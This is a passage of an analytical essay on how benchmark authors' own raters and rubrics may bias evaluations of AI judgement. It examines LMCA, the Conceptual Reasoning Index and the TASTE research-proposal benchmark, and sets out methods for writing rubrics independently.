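The shared set was a more careful test. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all 52 critiques, which attacked 19 positions; Gloor rated the first 43 and Finnveden the first 23. Nobody saw anyone else's scores during the initial round. Cooper didn't know which critiques belonged to the test, though the others usually did. The raters then discussed and updated their scores during two meetings totaling seven to eight hours, and spent more time doing so in writing.

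The yardstick was the average of everyone's final ratings.

| Custom weighted loss against the average final rating | All 52 critiques | Critiques that all six people rated |
|---|---|---|
| People's initial ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| People's final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 ± 0.031 | 0.153 ± 0.036 |

We can learn little from the final ratings about how people compare with models. The raters had spent hours in discussion, which brought their scores and the average they were judged against closer together, and GPT-5 took no part in it. That average also included each person's own final score. With four to six raters per critique, this shrinks a person's distance from the average to between three quarters and five sixths of their distance from the other raters' average. Scoring each person only against the others would remove this advantage,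 and the final losses would still be about 0.09 at most. Including a person's own score therefore explains only a small part of the gap, but rescoring can't correct for the effect of the discussion.

Using people's initial ratings makes the comparison fairer and reduces their lead over GPT-5. On the critiques that all six people rated, the person furthest from the group had an initial score of 0.149, close to GPT-5's 0.153. That subset is small, and the uncertainty on the human figures is as high as 0.073. Across the full set of 52 critiques, every person did better than GPT-5, even with their initial ratings.

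Cooper's first ratings had a loss of 0.123, near the high end of the human range, which matters because Cooper's ratings are the only labels for most of the dataset. When Cooper rechecked most of these ratings before the meetings, the loss fell to 0.077. Cooper did this alone, which could fix oversights but gave no reason to adopt a colleague's taste, so the drop suggests that much of the initial loss came from noise. Many of the first ratings also dated from earlier versions of the rubric. Cooper could see the best LLM judges' assessments while rechecking, but felt that they added little beyond what a second look provided.

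Noise in the labels makes every candidate look worse. The team estimates that a perfect judge, meaning one that always gives the group's final average, would still have a loss of 0.126 against Cooper's first ratings. GPT-5's loss against the same ratings was 0.206, so much of its apparent error would remain even for a perfect judge.

### The disagreements that survived

Most large disagreements came from different readings of a text or different standards for how much detail a refutation needs. Discussion reduced the vast majority of them to a gap of 0.3 or less between any two raters. In one case, raters with opposite views about a critique's conclusion still came to agree closely on the critique's strength. This supports the idea behind the dataset and counts against the suspicion that the raters agree only because they share beliefs.

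Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the position that poverty doesn't reduce anyone's freedom, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth. According to the critique, it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Whether the critique works depends on how compelling the comparison feels. Oesterheld gave the critique 0.78 overall, Kastner and Nguyen gave it 0.70, and Cooper gave it 0.35.

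When Cooper's ratings serve as the golden label, the label on this item reflects one rater's view, and three other raters disagree with it. A model that copied all of Kastner's scores would incur a loss of 0.31, well above GPT-5's average, and would look like a poor judge of philosophy because it agreed with most of the philosophers.

Another disagreement that remained concerns a proposal that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique is that people have a right to choose where they live. The raters couldn't agree on how far the proposal had already accounted for that objection, and their overall scores range from 0.13 (Oesterheld) to 0.70 (Kastner). In the third case, the raters continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.

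These raters work closely together, use the same rubric and had hours to talk. Experts from other traditions would probably disagree more often. One position in the dataset compares selecting a deaf embryo in IVF with deafening a newborn. The critique of this position relies on a person-affecting view, which holds roughly that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. In scoring the critique, the team tried to balance its initial appeal against the known objections to person-affecting views, but they didn't always agree on the right balance. A philosopher who has spent a career answering those objections would weigh them differently.

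### Safeguards and gaps

The team took several precautions. Raters normally saw neither the source of a critique nor its tags, although some early ratings predate that rule. The team also told raters not to change a score merely because others disagreed. The dataset keeps the ratings from before and after discussion, so anyone with access can measure how much discussion changed them.

Hiding the source of a critique helps less when the style reveals it. Cooper and colleagues say that it is often obvious when a language model wrote a critique. Model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the authors wrote themselves have a distinct style and are almost always strong, at least by the team's own ratings. A rater who recognises a colleague's prose can therefore expect a good critique before reading the argument. The authors may in fact write good critiques, but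 only a reader who doesn't know their style could confirm it. Cooper and colleagues also warn that a model could score well by picking up on these differences without understanding the arguments.

Two other procedures involve LLM judges, and they push the scores in opposite directions.

To find hard items, the team generated many critiques with models, had its best LLM judges rate them, and picked from those the judges disagreed on most. When two judges' ratings are far apart, at least one must be far from the label, so this selection tends to lower the scores of those judges and of similar models. The team also added some critiques that the judges rated highly, rightly or wrongly. The authors made the final choice by hand in both cases, looking for diverse, suitable and interesting critiques. But because the search started from the LLM judges' ratings, the human ratings can still look better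 by comparison, as with the model-filtered questions in the previous section.

Cooper also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest LLM judges. This catches real mistakes, but not those that Cooper and the models both made. It also moves the labels closer to the models' ratings, which raises the models' scores. The comparison with the three co-authors avoids this problem because it uses Cooper's first ratings, but it still includes the items selected with the help of LLM judges.

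The largest gap is the lack of experts with no connection to the team. Such experts would also find it hard to fill this gap, because the dataset isn't public. In the 2025 release note, the team offered about 500 of more than 1,000 rated critiques, and only to applicants whom it knew or could assess very easily. There are good reasons to restrict a test set, such as keeping it out of training data, but this restriction meant that people close to the team were the most likely to be able to check its labels.

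The authors come close to raising this problem in one remark. After reporting that clashes of intuition caused far less disagreement than differences of interpretation, they add that it is possible that "with a different choice of raters, our results would differ". They apply this only to the causes of disagreement, but they should also have applied it to the comparison with GPT-5, which depends even more on the choice of raters.

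### What the lead over GPT-5 is evidence for

Cooper's ratings clearly reflect more than one person's whims, since three colleagues who knew the rubric and the team's standards could reproduce them fairly well. They came closer to his ratings than GPT-5, the best model at the time, did in 2025.

As in the variance model of the previous section, the co-authors' lead over GPT-5 could come from better judgement of arguments or from sharing Cooper's views. To test this, three philosophers from different schools, none of whom knew the team, could rate the 209 critiques that Cooper and Oesterheld both rated. Losses around 0.14, like Oesterheld's, would mean that the lead holds for experts in general, while losses near 0.21 would mean that it is specific to this team.

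The models also had less guidance in part of the evaluation. The prompt used for the paper's main ranking included the paragraph on the overall score but not the rules about ambiguous positions or priced-in points. The team found that giving models worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some errors. Some of the models' disagreement with Cooper may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the rules, which a longer prompt could fix.

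### The 2026 release and the index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) announced a larger LMCA, with 560 position texts, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Most of the team now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques, and Oesterheld rated those 16. There are only 679 more ratings than critiques, so at least 782 critiques still have a single rater, almost always Cooper. The release reports no ratings by experts unconnected to the team.

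The scoring has improved. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the LMCA score is now the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. On the critique about freedom and legs, the four published ratings average 0.63, so the majority now outweighs Cooper. A model also no longer loses points for being generally harsh or lenient, as it would have under the custom weighted loss. But when a critique has only one rater, the average is that rater's score.

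The team estimates that noise in the labels limits even the best possible ratings to a score of about 85. It bases this estimate on agreement among its own raters, so 85 is the limit for a judge who has learned this group's standards. An excellent judge with different standards would have a lower limit, and nobody can say how much lower until outsiders have rated the same items.

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and two other benchmarks make up 20% each. Authorship matters less in both of them.

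DTBench tests decision theory, mostly with questions about agents whose choices other parties can predict or copy. Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of its 407 scored questions and Cooper checked every answer, so the same two people again control both the questions and the answer key. But these questions have objectively correct answers that another theorist could derive, and Epoch AI notes that random guessing gets 40%. The index leaves out another 130 questions on which decision theorists legitimately differ, such as whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already decided whether to fill one of the boxes based on its forecast of the choice. Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the scored questions correctly, which would seem unlikely if the key were full of one theorist's private opinions.

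ACCoRD checks whether the probabilities or preferences given by separate copies of a model are consistent with each other, so it doesn't need a golden label for what is true. For instance, a model should never rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone. The team checked and approved the 567 constraints that count towards the index, but the constraints come from logic.

LMCA makes up 60% of the index, so a model that lost ten points on LMCA because it followed another school of thought would lose six on the index. The top index score on 10 August 2026 was 73.6 ± 2.1 (95% interval), for Claude Opus 5. The estimated ceiling is 91, which is 60% of the LMCA ceiling of 85 plus the full 40 points from the other two benchmarks. Cooper and colleagues expect models to start reaching the LMCA ceiling about a year after the release. Models close to that ceiling will differ by only a few points, so a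 modest shift in scores due to authorship could decide which one ranks first.

The bias matters less when comparing versions of the same model. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used LMCA and DTBench to see whether their training had changed models' conceptual reasoning. Labels that favour one school would lower the score both before and after training, so most of the bias would cancel out unless the training had changed the model's philosophical leanings.

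### A judge trained on these ratings

A model can also learn the team's judgement directly. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, to predict the expert's rating as a single digit from 0 to 9. On one of five data splits, its weighted pairwise ranking error on unseen critiques fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training set. After twelve passes it was 0.053, although that run used only 262 critiques. In a separate small test, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050.

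A few hundred ratings were enough to halve the error. The model may have learned to recognise good arguments, or it may have learned what these raters like. The lower error fits both explanations, because the ratings of the unseen critiques come from the same source as the training data.

The details suggest that much of the gain was real learning. Most of it came from critiques that the expert had scored at 0.1 or below. Before training, the model gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written critiques in that group and 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it scored none of them that high. Few outside experts would defend critiques that bad, although the selection of items by LLM judges may have exaggerated how often the untrained model overrates bad critiques. The gain also persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, which rules out simple memorization of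 phrasing. But rewording leaves the argument unchanged, so the model could still have learned the expert's dislike of certain kinds of argument.

As a next step, the researchers propose training other models to satisfy such a judge. The LMCA team has also tested a method in which one model writes a new critique and another scores it, guided by the rubric and a few of the team's ratings. In both cases the team's standards would shape what models write as well as how they judge, and a high LMCA score would then partly reflect training on the taste of the people who set the test. Outside experts could find out how much the results depend on taste by rating only the critiques on which the trained and untrained judges differ most, leaving out those so weak that nobody would defend them.

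## An example with recruited experts: judging AI safety research proposals

LMCA's authors supplied nearly all of its labels. In TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation, August 2026), a model picks the better of two research proposals. Baig and colleagues wrote the rubric but paid ten other researchers to apply it. Nobody carried out the proposed projects, so the researchers' preferences can't be checked against outcomes.

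### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

The proposals are based on 93 projects that full-time researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from each pitch to questions that might have led to it. The authors added questions of their own and ended up with 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question, graded them in groups of four, and kept the best of each group. From the remaining 20 for each question, an AI agent chose three, favouring those that most resembled one of the human pitches. This left 135 proposals of about 280 words each.

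Four of the ten researchers rated the three proposals for each question. They first worked alone, scoring each proposal from 1 to 5 and rating their confidence on that question as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and each person revised their own scores. The schedule allowed 90 minutes of solo work and 60 minutes of discussion for every five questions, or six and four minutes per proposal.

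To build the test, the authors started with every pair of proposals that the same researcher had scored. They kept a pair if the researcher was strongly confident in both ratings after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. That left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the authors limited each proposal to ten pairs. The final set has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, and 74 of the pairs compare proposals for different questions.

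### How one rater's preference becomes the label

Suppose a researcher called Ana gives proposal X a 4 and proposal Y, written for another question, a 2. After discussing each rating with a partner, she has strong confidence in both. X becomes the correct answer, and nobody else's opinion affects the label.

The human baseline comes from held-out raters, whose judgements played no part in the label. For each proposal, these are the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Suppose they gave X scores of 3 and 2 and Y scores of 2 and 3. The method draws one score for each proposal at random. A draw of 3 for X and 2 for Y agrees with Ana's preference, and a draw of 2 for X and 3 for Y disagrees. The other two combinations are ties, which the method discards. When both proposals answer the same question, the method instead checks whether each rater in the other pair shares Ana's preference.

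So nobody who discussed a proposal with Ana helps to validate her label on it, whereas LMCA's raters were compared with an average that included their own scores. The separation isn't complete, because there are only ten researchers and someone who opposes Ana on one question may have been her partner on another.

On the final set, the held-out raters agreed with the labels on 77% of the 85 pairs that did not end in ties. Baig and colleagues think this figure is slightly too low, because the two drawn scores can come from people who use the scale differently. They got 83% when they counted only pairs where one held-out rater had scored both proposals, but that covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

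### What discussion and confidence did for agreement

The paper reports that agreement with held-out raters rose from 53% before discussion and filtering to 68% after. The full figures, for proposals answering the same question, show where the rise came from.

| Agreement with the other pair | Weak confidence | Medium | Strong | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
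| After discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement between the pairs. Across all confidence levels, agreement fell slightly, from 53% to 49%. It rose only among strong-confidence ratings, from 59% to 68%, in small samples of 70 and 58 comparisons. The standard error of the difference is about 8.5 points, so chance could explain the whole rise. One researcher, R1, supplied 30 of the 58 preferences, and R1's agreement barely changed (59% to 62%). The other six people who gave strong-confidence preferences after discussion reached 75% agreement on the remaining 28.

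Baig and colleagues also tried averaging partners' solo scores without discussion, which gave 57%. They conclude that discussion added something averaging can't. That is plausible, but the 57% is based on 44 comparisons, and the gap to 68% is only slightly more than its standard error.

The discussion transcripts give a better reason to think that talking helped. A language model sorted 129 disagreements by cause and attributed 17% to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to one person not knowing about earlier work, both of which a conversation can settle. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently. In those cases one partner may simply have given way to the other. But if two partners had talked each other into an eccentric view, their agreement with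 the held-out pair, who took no part in their discussion, would have fallen. With enough data, the design can therefore distinguish persuasion from correction, which LMCA's final ratings can't.

Requiring a two-point gap raised agreement further, from 68% to 83% for proposals on the same question and from 64% to 79% for proposals on different questions. The 77% therefore describes cases that at least one researcher found clear. In the unfiltered solo ratings, experts agreed with each other about as often as they would by chance.

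### How firm the gap between 77% and 60% is

The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. The usual standard error for a percentage is √(p(1 − p) / n). For the human estimate, that is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 85), or 4.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 68% to 86%. For Fable 5, it is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92), or 5.1 points, which gives an interval of 50% to 70%. The 17-point gap has a standard error of about 6.9 points, so its 95% interval is roughly 4 to 30 points.

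This calculation treats the 92 pairs as independent, but they aren't, because they are drawn from the same 50 proposals. If they carry only as much information as 46 independent pairs, the interval for the gap widens to include zero. The gap also varies a good deal with the choice of pairs.

| Pairs | Held-out researchers | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 92 | 77% | 60% |
| The 52 without the four most frequent proposals | about 70% | 62% |
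| The 74 joining different questions | 76% | 69% with the questions shown, 61% with them hidden |
| The 18 on a single question | 82% | 31% with the question shown, 47% with it hidden |

Without the four proposals that reached the cap, the gap shrinks to about 8 points, well within sampling error. The held-out raters must have agreed with the label on roughly 85% to 90% of the pairs containing one of those four. A single proposal that nearly everyone finds excellent or terrible can supply ten easy points.

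The ranking of the models is even less informative. The 19 models scored between 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 60%, with an average of 52% and a standard deviation of 5.1 points. If 19 people had independently flipped coins for all 92 pairs, their scores would have had a standard deviation of 5.2 points, and the best of them would typically have scored just under 60%. There is some further evidence in favour of Fable 5, whose score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and from 46% to 58% when it rated proposals one at a time. But for some models, the wording of the prompt matters as much as effort. Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict the researcher's rating and 62% when asked for its own judgement.

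The 25-point gap between the held-out researchers and the average model is more reliable. It would still be clear even if the effective sample size were half the number of pairs.

### What recruiting the raters fixed

The human baseline excludes the authors' ratings. The held-out researchers and the models are both measured against a label they did not write, so the comparison removes the advantage that Cooper's co-authors may have had from knowing Cooper's habits.

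Each label still records one person's view. R1 supplied 38 of the 92 labels, two others supplied a combined 41, and four of the ten researchers supplied none. On 16 pairs, most of the held-out ratings went against the label. Those 16 labels explain little of Fable 5's shortfall, because it matched 56% of them and only 64% of the 63 labels that the held-out ratings supported.

In one experiment, Baig and colleagues showed the models examples of the researchers' past scores and comments, from which the models could learn individual raters' tastes. Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' written explanations often relied on crude rules about a rater, such as that R1 is a conservative scorer who marks down ideas that lean on synthetic data. Baig and colleagues left the examples out of the main test, which was sensible, because a model that learns R1's dislikes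 can gain points without judging research any better.

### What the authors still controlled

The authors' standards influence the labels through the rubric. Raters are asked to judge as if they were mentors in Anthropic's programme, and to give a 5 only to ideas that would make a good post on Anthropic's alignment blog. A 1 means a typical idea from a language model. Raters also read that current models do not distinguish well between these extremes, and that raters should aim for better taste than the models have. This instruction might lead a rater to distrust a judgement that sounds like a model's, which would lower the models' scores.

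Fable 5 scored 46% without the rubric and 60% with it. Part of that gain may come from knowing what the task was, but the gain also suggests that the labels reflect standards the authors wrote down. A researcher who thinks the field most needs slow theoretical work would lose points under a rubric built around four-month experiments, even if ten independent people applied it.

In the rubric, the authors told raters that every proposal answered its question well enough, so they should judge content and not fit. The models saw the same rule but often judged fit anyway. A classifier found that fit drove 42% of their explanations on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% on pairs from different questions. When the authors hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on the same-question pairs.

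Fable 5 scored 31% on those pairs, well below chance, so it was probably rewarding something that the researchers penalised. One discussion summary contains a possible example. A researcher marked down a proposal for "just executing the prompt", while their partner preferred it as a simple first step. Whether a direct answer shows a lack of imagination is a matter of taste, and many supervisors would agree with the partner.

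The authors had applied the opposite standard when selecting the proposals. They warned the Opus 4.6 grader that proposals drifting into adjacent topics, even interesting ones, "score terribly". The two rules are consistent if the grader removed every off-topic proposal, but the authors assumed this and the raters had no say in it. About 5% of the raters' disagreements were still about how well a proposal answered its question.

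Hiding the question on these 18 pairs would raise Fable 5's overall score by only about 2 points. If it had also matched the held-out raters' 82% on them, its total would have been about 68%, closing roughly half of the gap.

### Filters chosen on the same ratings

Baig and colleagues measured how much each filter raised agreement, then used the same ratings to estimate human performance. They examined 24 combinations of confidence, discussion stage, score gap and type of pair. The two they used for the benchmark had the highest agreement, at 79% and 83%, while the other 22 ranged from 42% to 68%. Picking the best results from a noisy table tends to overstate them, so agreement in new ratings under the same filters would probably be somewhat below 77%.

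There are reasons not to overstate this. Even without seeing any data, most people would have chosen to filter for strong confidence and a large score gap. The rule for dropping pairs under the cap did not depend on agreement, and dropping pairs at random instead gave estimates from 70% to 82%, with a median of 77%.

A second batch of ratings is more worrying. It covered 24 further questions, with proposals generated from published papers and only four of the ten researchers taking part. Agreement was much lower, which the team took as a sign that the data was worse, so they left it out of the benchmark. The data may well have been worse, but if low agreement is a reason to exclude data, the human score on the remaining questions will look high even if experts disagree about most proposals.

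The raters also came from one research community. Baig and colleagues recruited them through MATS, a training programme in AI safety, and Constellation, a research centre. The raters had between six months and four years of experience, and the group's background included the Anthropic Fellows Program itself. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that the raters' views may not represent those of other safety researchers. If people in this community share a taste that models lack, some of the 77% reflects that taste. The solo ratings are evidence against a very strong shared taste, since raters who had one should have agreed on more than 53% of pairs. But six minutes of reading per proposal could have hidden a weaker shared taste.

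### The models did not get to talk

When the benchmark appeared, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed and revised their judgements, while the models had no opportunity to do so. The researchers' agreement rose above chance only after the discussion, so the reader doubted that the data supported the conclusion that models do worse than researchers.

In its reply, the benchmark's team accepted both facts. It argued that raising a model's reasoning effort is a better way to give it more time, because a capable reasoning model should use that time more efficiently than it would by following a script in which it imitates two people talking. The team also conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers do after discussion. It had left this out because only two people were involved, and each spent less than an hour per label.

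Other research partly supports the argument about reasoning effort. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single models with five multi-agent arrangements, including debate. With the same thinking budget, a single model did at least as well unless it had trouble using its context. Those questions had checkable answers, though, which makes them different from judging a proposal. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six newer models propose experiments, either alone or as a team of two proposers, a critic and a leader. The teams cost more and did not produce measurably better experiments. This study is closer in subject, but it tested how well models write proposals more than how well they judge them.

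Neither result settles what would happen on TASTE. Two researchers know different things, so one can tell the other about a paper they missed. Copies of one model have the same knowledge, so they have less information to exchange, though discussion between models from different companies might help more. More reasoning also didn't help most models on this test. Only Fable 5 improved in both formats, which weakens the team's argument that effort is a good substitute for discussion.

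The objection is right about the wording of the conclusion. A human baseline without discussion, comparing the held-out researchers' solo scores with the 92 existing labels, would show how much the wording matters. The paper doesn't report this figure, although the data for it exists.

The pairs that join different questions allow a rough estimate of how often a researcher working alone would agree with the post-discussion labels. For strong-confidence labels with a two-point gap, agreement was 59% when both sides used solo ratings and 79% when both used post-discussion ratings. In a two-way choice with independent errors, the excess over chance, 2p − 1, where p is the agreement rate, is the product of one factor for each side. It is 0.18 at 59% and 0.58 at 79%. If discussion improved both sides equally, comparing solo ratings with post-discussion labels would give an excess of √(0.18 × 0.58)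 = 0.32, or about 66% agreement. This is only a guess because the two sets of pairs differ, but it would put a researcher working alone much closer to Fable 5's 60% than to 77%.

### Newer models and similar tests

The published scores cover models released up to July 2026. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to the top scorer, but no TASTE scores for it or for OpenAI's GPT-6 models seem to have appeared by early December. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48% on TASTE. Its score of 59.7% comes from TASTE-Bench, a separate test described in *The Tasteful Agent* (2026).

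Newer models have done much better on *TasteVal*, a test of research taste that depends on results. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments efficiently enough to match the score of the best human expert on each task with less than half the compute. Its predecessor, Opus 5, scored at chance on TASTE. These results come from different models and test different skills, since *TasteVal* lets a model learn from each experiment before it plans the next. Still, a low score on TASTE is weak evidence that a model chooses research badly.

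Later papers have cited TASTE without its qualifications. Kanke cites it as finding that automated judges reproduce expert preferences little better than chance, and *IdeaTaste* (2026) lists it among the evidence that judgements of single research ideas are not yet reliable. Both descriptions fit the model scores, but neither mentions that the experts agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering.

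## Having the rubric and reference answers written independently

The ten outside researchers who labelled TASTE used a rubric that the benchmark's authors wrote, so the authors' standards could still influence the labels. To prevent this, builders also have to let other people write the rubric and test the reference answers. That takes longer than having one team do everything, and several of the steps only work in the right order.

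### Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy

Psychotherapy researchers have studied this kind of conflict of interest for decades. The people who run a trial of two therapies have often developed, taught or practised one of them, and their preference for it is known as researcher allegiance. Luborsky and colleagues (1999) examined 29 comparisons of treatments and found a correlation of 0.85 between the researchers' allegiance and the outcome. Munder and colleagues (2013) pooled 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26. They also found that the correlation varied with whether the meta-analysts themselves favoured the idea of allegiance bias.

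The correlation doesn't prove bias, because researchers may come to favour a therapy after seeing it work. But a researcher can bias a trial towards a favoured therapy without cheating, for instance by training its therapists more carefully or by choosing an outcome scale that measures the symptoms it targets. Choosing the scale is the closest equivalent to writing a rubric, and careful grading doesn't correct for a one-sided rubric any more than assigning patients at random corrects for a one-sided scale.

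### Fix the question

The builders should first write down the claim they want the benchmark to support, because it determines who should write the rubric. A claim that models write flood advice a council can act on needs rubric writers who have advised councils, while a claim that models analyse floods as well as hydrologists do needs hydrologists. Raters using TASTE's rubric had to judge as mentors in Anthropic's fellowship programme, so the rubric suits a claim about that programme better than one about research taste in general.

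Outsiders can help at this stage too. For *LifeSciBench*, a set of 750 life-science tasks, Liu, Ho and colleagues asked practising scientists which kinds of work they do most often and organised the benchmark around the answers.

Settling the question first takes little time, but it usually leads to a narrower headline claim. If the builders skip this step, they may find later that one rubric writer imagined a town council as the reader and another imagined a journal. They then have to go back and decide who the reader is, because arguing over individual criteria won't resolve the difference.

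### Recruit people who did not write the tasks

The rubric writers should have had no part in writing the tasks. They also shouldn't supply the human baseline, because someone who has written a rubric knows expectations that the rubric doesn't state.

In ProfBench, the same specialist wrote each task and its rubric because Wang and colleagues wanted each task to draw on that specialist's expertise. They compensated with close review. Specialists had to justify each criterion in writing and could contribute at most five tasks, and reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage.

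That is a high rate, so the reviewers clearly did more than approve what they were given. But they started from the author's list, and it is easier to improve a criterion than to notice that one is missing or unnecessary. For example, one published finance task asks for a memo on how a vaccine fund raised money on capital markets and whether other causes could copy it. One criterion requires the memo to say that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective investments in health, but a banker could write an excellent memo without mentioning this.

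For *LifeSciBench*, 173 scientists wrote both the tasks and the rubrics. *LifeSciBench* cautions readers that OpenAI built the benchmark and that its own model, GPT-Rosalind, came first. Using external writers guards against rubrics that favour the company's models, but each rubric can still reflect the taste of the scientist who wrote it.

A separate group of 453 experts then reviewed the tasks, and at least 96.5% agreed with each of four statements about their realism, reasoning, grounding and usefulness. A reviewer can agree with all four and still think that the rubric rewards the wrong answer. In the sample task, a model analyses data from a cervical tumour and recommends the one or two most promising targeted therapies. The sample rubric gives points for naming five drug targets, and three more points for a remark about checkpoint inhibitors, a type of drug that doesn't appear in the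 task. A thorough answer might well discuss all five targets before choosing, but a scientist who names only one or two, as instructed, loses points. The rubric has these extra requirements even though the earlier review included a check for anything that the question didn't ask for.

If writing the rubric takes half of the 10 to 20 hours that a ProfBench task requires, two outside writers would add 10 to 20 hours per task, or 800 to 1,600 hours for all 80 tasks. A builder who can't commission that much work could get outside rubrics for a random fifth of the tasks, which would take 160 to 320 hours, and check how much the scores change.

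Recruiting outsiders doesn't make the rubrics independent if the recruits are the authors' former students or colleagues, or if they learned the task from the authors' worked examples. Their rubrics will then resemble what the authors would have written, and readers may mistake that similarity for independent agreement.

### Separate the people who set standards from those who apply them

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, senior practitioners explained in interviews how they judge AI answers, and a small internal group turned the interviews into written standards. Two experts who had not helped develop the standards then used them to label a set of answers about the news. If a standard makes sense only to its authors, two such raters will tend to disagree, so this arrangement can expose rules that were never written down.

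On held-out items, the two raters' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.83 for the type of source cited and 0.72 for neutrality. It was 0.65 for the direction of any political lean, just below the project's threshold of 0.67.

Like ProfBench's high kappa, these figures don't show whether outsiders would have chosen the same standards. One standard counts refusing to argue a requested viewpoint as a failure of neutrality, but many editors would consider the refusal neutral. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* acknowledges that reasonable people can disagree about these standards, and leaves open whether an equally qualified panel would have produced different labels.

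LLM judges seem to agree much more when they share a rubric. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), the average correlation between judges was about 0.59 when they reused identical rubrics, but only 0.22 to 0.25 when each wrote its own.

The project's method for settling disputes also weakens the separation. When the two raters disagreed, a senior expert chose the label, so the most contestable items were decided at the same senior level as the standards. A different outside expert could decide these cases instead, though this would require more recruiting.

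### Write two rubrics before seeing any answers

Two people should write rubrics separately, before either sees a candidate's answer. Someone who has just read an impressive answer may write criteria that describe it. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two annotators wrote separate rubrics from the instruction alone, each with two to ten yes-or-no criteria.

Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, followed a similar order with BusinessCaseBench, a set of 615 questions from business-school cases. The reference answers come from the solutions that publishers supply to instructors, so nobody wrote them to compare AI models. An automated pipeline turned each solution into a checklist, and an LLM judge applied it to the models' answers.

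For the check, three people with experience of grading business cases worked through seven steps:

1. They judged whether the question and the instructor's solution were usable.
2. They wrote their own rubric.
3. They saw a model's answer for the first time and graded it with that rubric.
4. They saw the automated rubric and rated it.
5. They saw the automated score and rated it.
6. They compared the two rubrics.
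7. They compared the two scores.

The agreement results cover ten assignments that all three people completed.

| Stage | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the automated rubric and score | Rank correlation between human and automated scores | 0.54 |
| Before | Human and automated scores within 10 points of each other | 40% |
| Before | Two people's scores within 10 points of each other | 46.7% |
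| After seeing them | Automated rubric acceptable or mainly acceptable | 100% |
| After | Automated score acceptable or mainly acceptable | 96% |
| After | Automated score as good as or better than their own | 74% |

With ten assignments and three people, there are thirty pairs of scores of each kind, so 40% and 46.7% differ by two pairs. The automated score was therefore about as close to a person's score as another person's was. But the people's scores weren't very close to one another, and on one assignment they ranged from 0% to 100% for the same answer.

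The high approval rates in the lower half of the table are harder to interpret. The annotators may have recognised that several rubrics can be valid, or they may have found a finished, professional-looking checklist hard to reject. The results from before they saw the checklist are more reliable evidence.

The automated scores were also 6.4 points higher on average. Patel and colleagues report that the leading models score above 87%. Subtracting 6.4 points would put them in the low eighties, although ten assignments are too few for a precise figure.

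The annotators had read the instructor's solution before writing their rubrics. All the rubrics therefore drew on the same answer, and their agreement can't show whether a different solution to the case deserves credit. In a stricter procedure, each person would write a rubric from the case and the question, then save it before opening the solution.

In the earlier variance model, adding a second rubric writer with an unrelated view reduces the advantage of sharing a writer's view from 0.20 to 0.11. When the labels are the average of the two writers' judgments, someone who shares one writer's view scores 0.84, and an equally accurate outside expert scores 0.73. The gap disappears if nobody in the comparison shares either writer's view, which is another reason to keep rubric writers out of the baseline.

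Some faults in a rubric are hard to anticipate without seeing answers. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint editing, handled this well. Six experts revised model-drafted rubrics and then reviewed each other's work, which took about 150 hours in total. For 30 of the tasks, the annotators then produced solutions that were complete to varying degrees, and the team checked whether the rubrics scored them as expected. The team fixed the faults it found before testing any AI agents. A flood benchmark's team could similarly test its rubric on memos written for the purpose, including some deliberately bad ones.

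A criterion that matches an unusual phrase or fact in only one candidate's answer is a sign that somebody saw the answers too early.

### Compare and reconcile the two rubrics

In *RubricBench*, a senior reviewer merged each pair of rubrics and kept only the criteria that reflected a consensus. This makes the rubric easy to defend, but it can also remove valid alternatives. If one writer's rubric for the flood memo included building time and the other's didn't, a consensus rule would delete the criterion, and the civil engineer would again get no credit for discussing it.

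Sorting the differences by cause works better. Some are oversights, where one writer missed a criterion and will accept it on seeing it. Others arise because the writers read the task differently, so the task needs rewording. The rest are disagreements about what good work is. For these, the rubric can credit either approach, or the builders can keep both rubrics and publish the scores under each.

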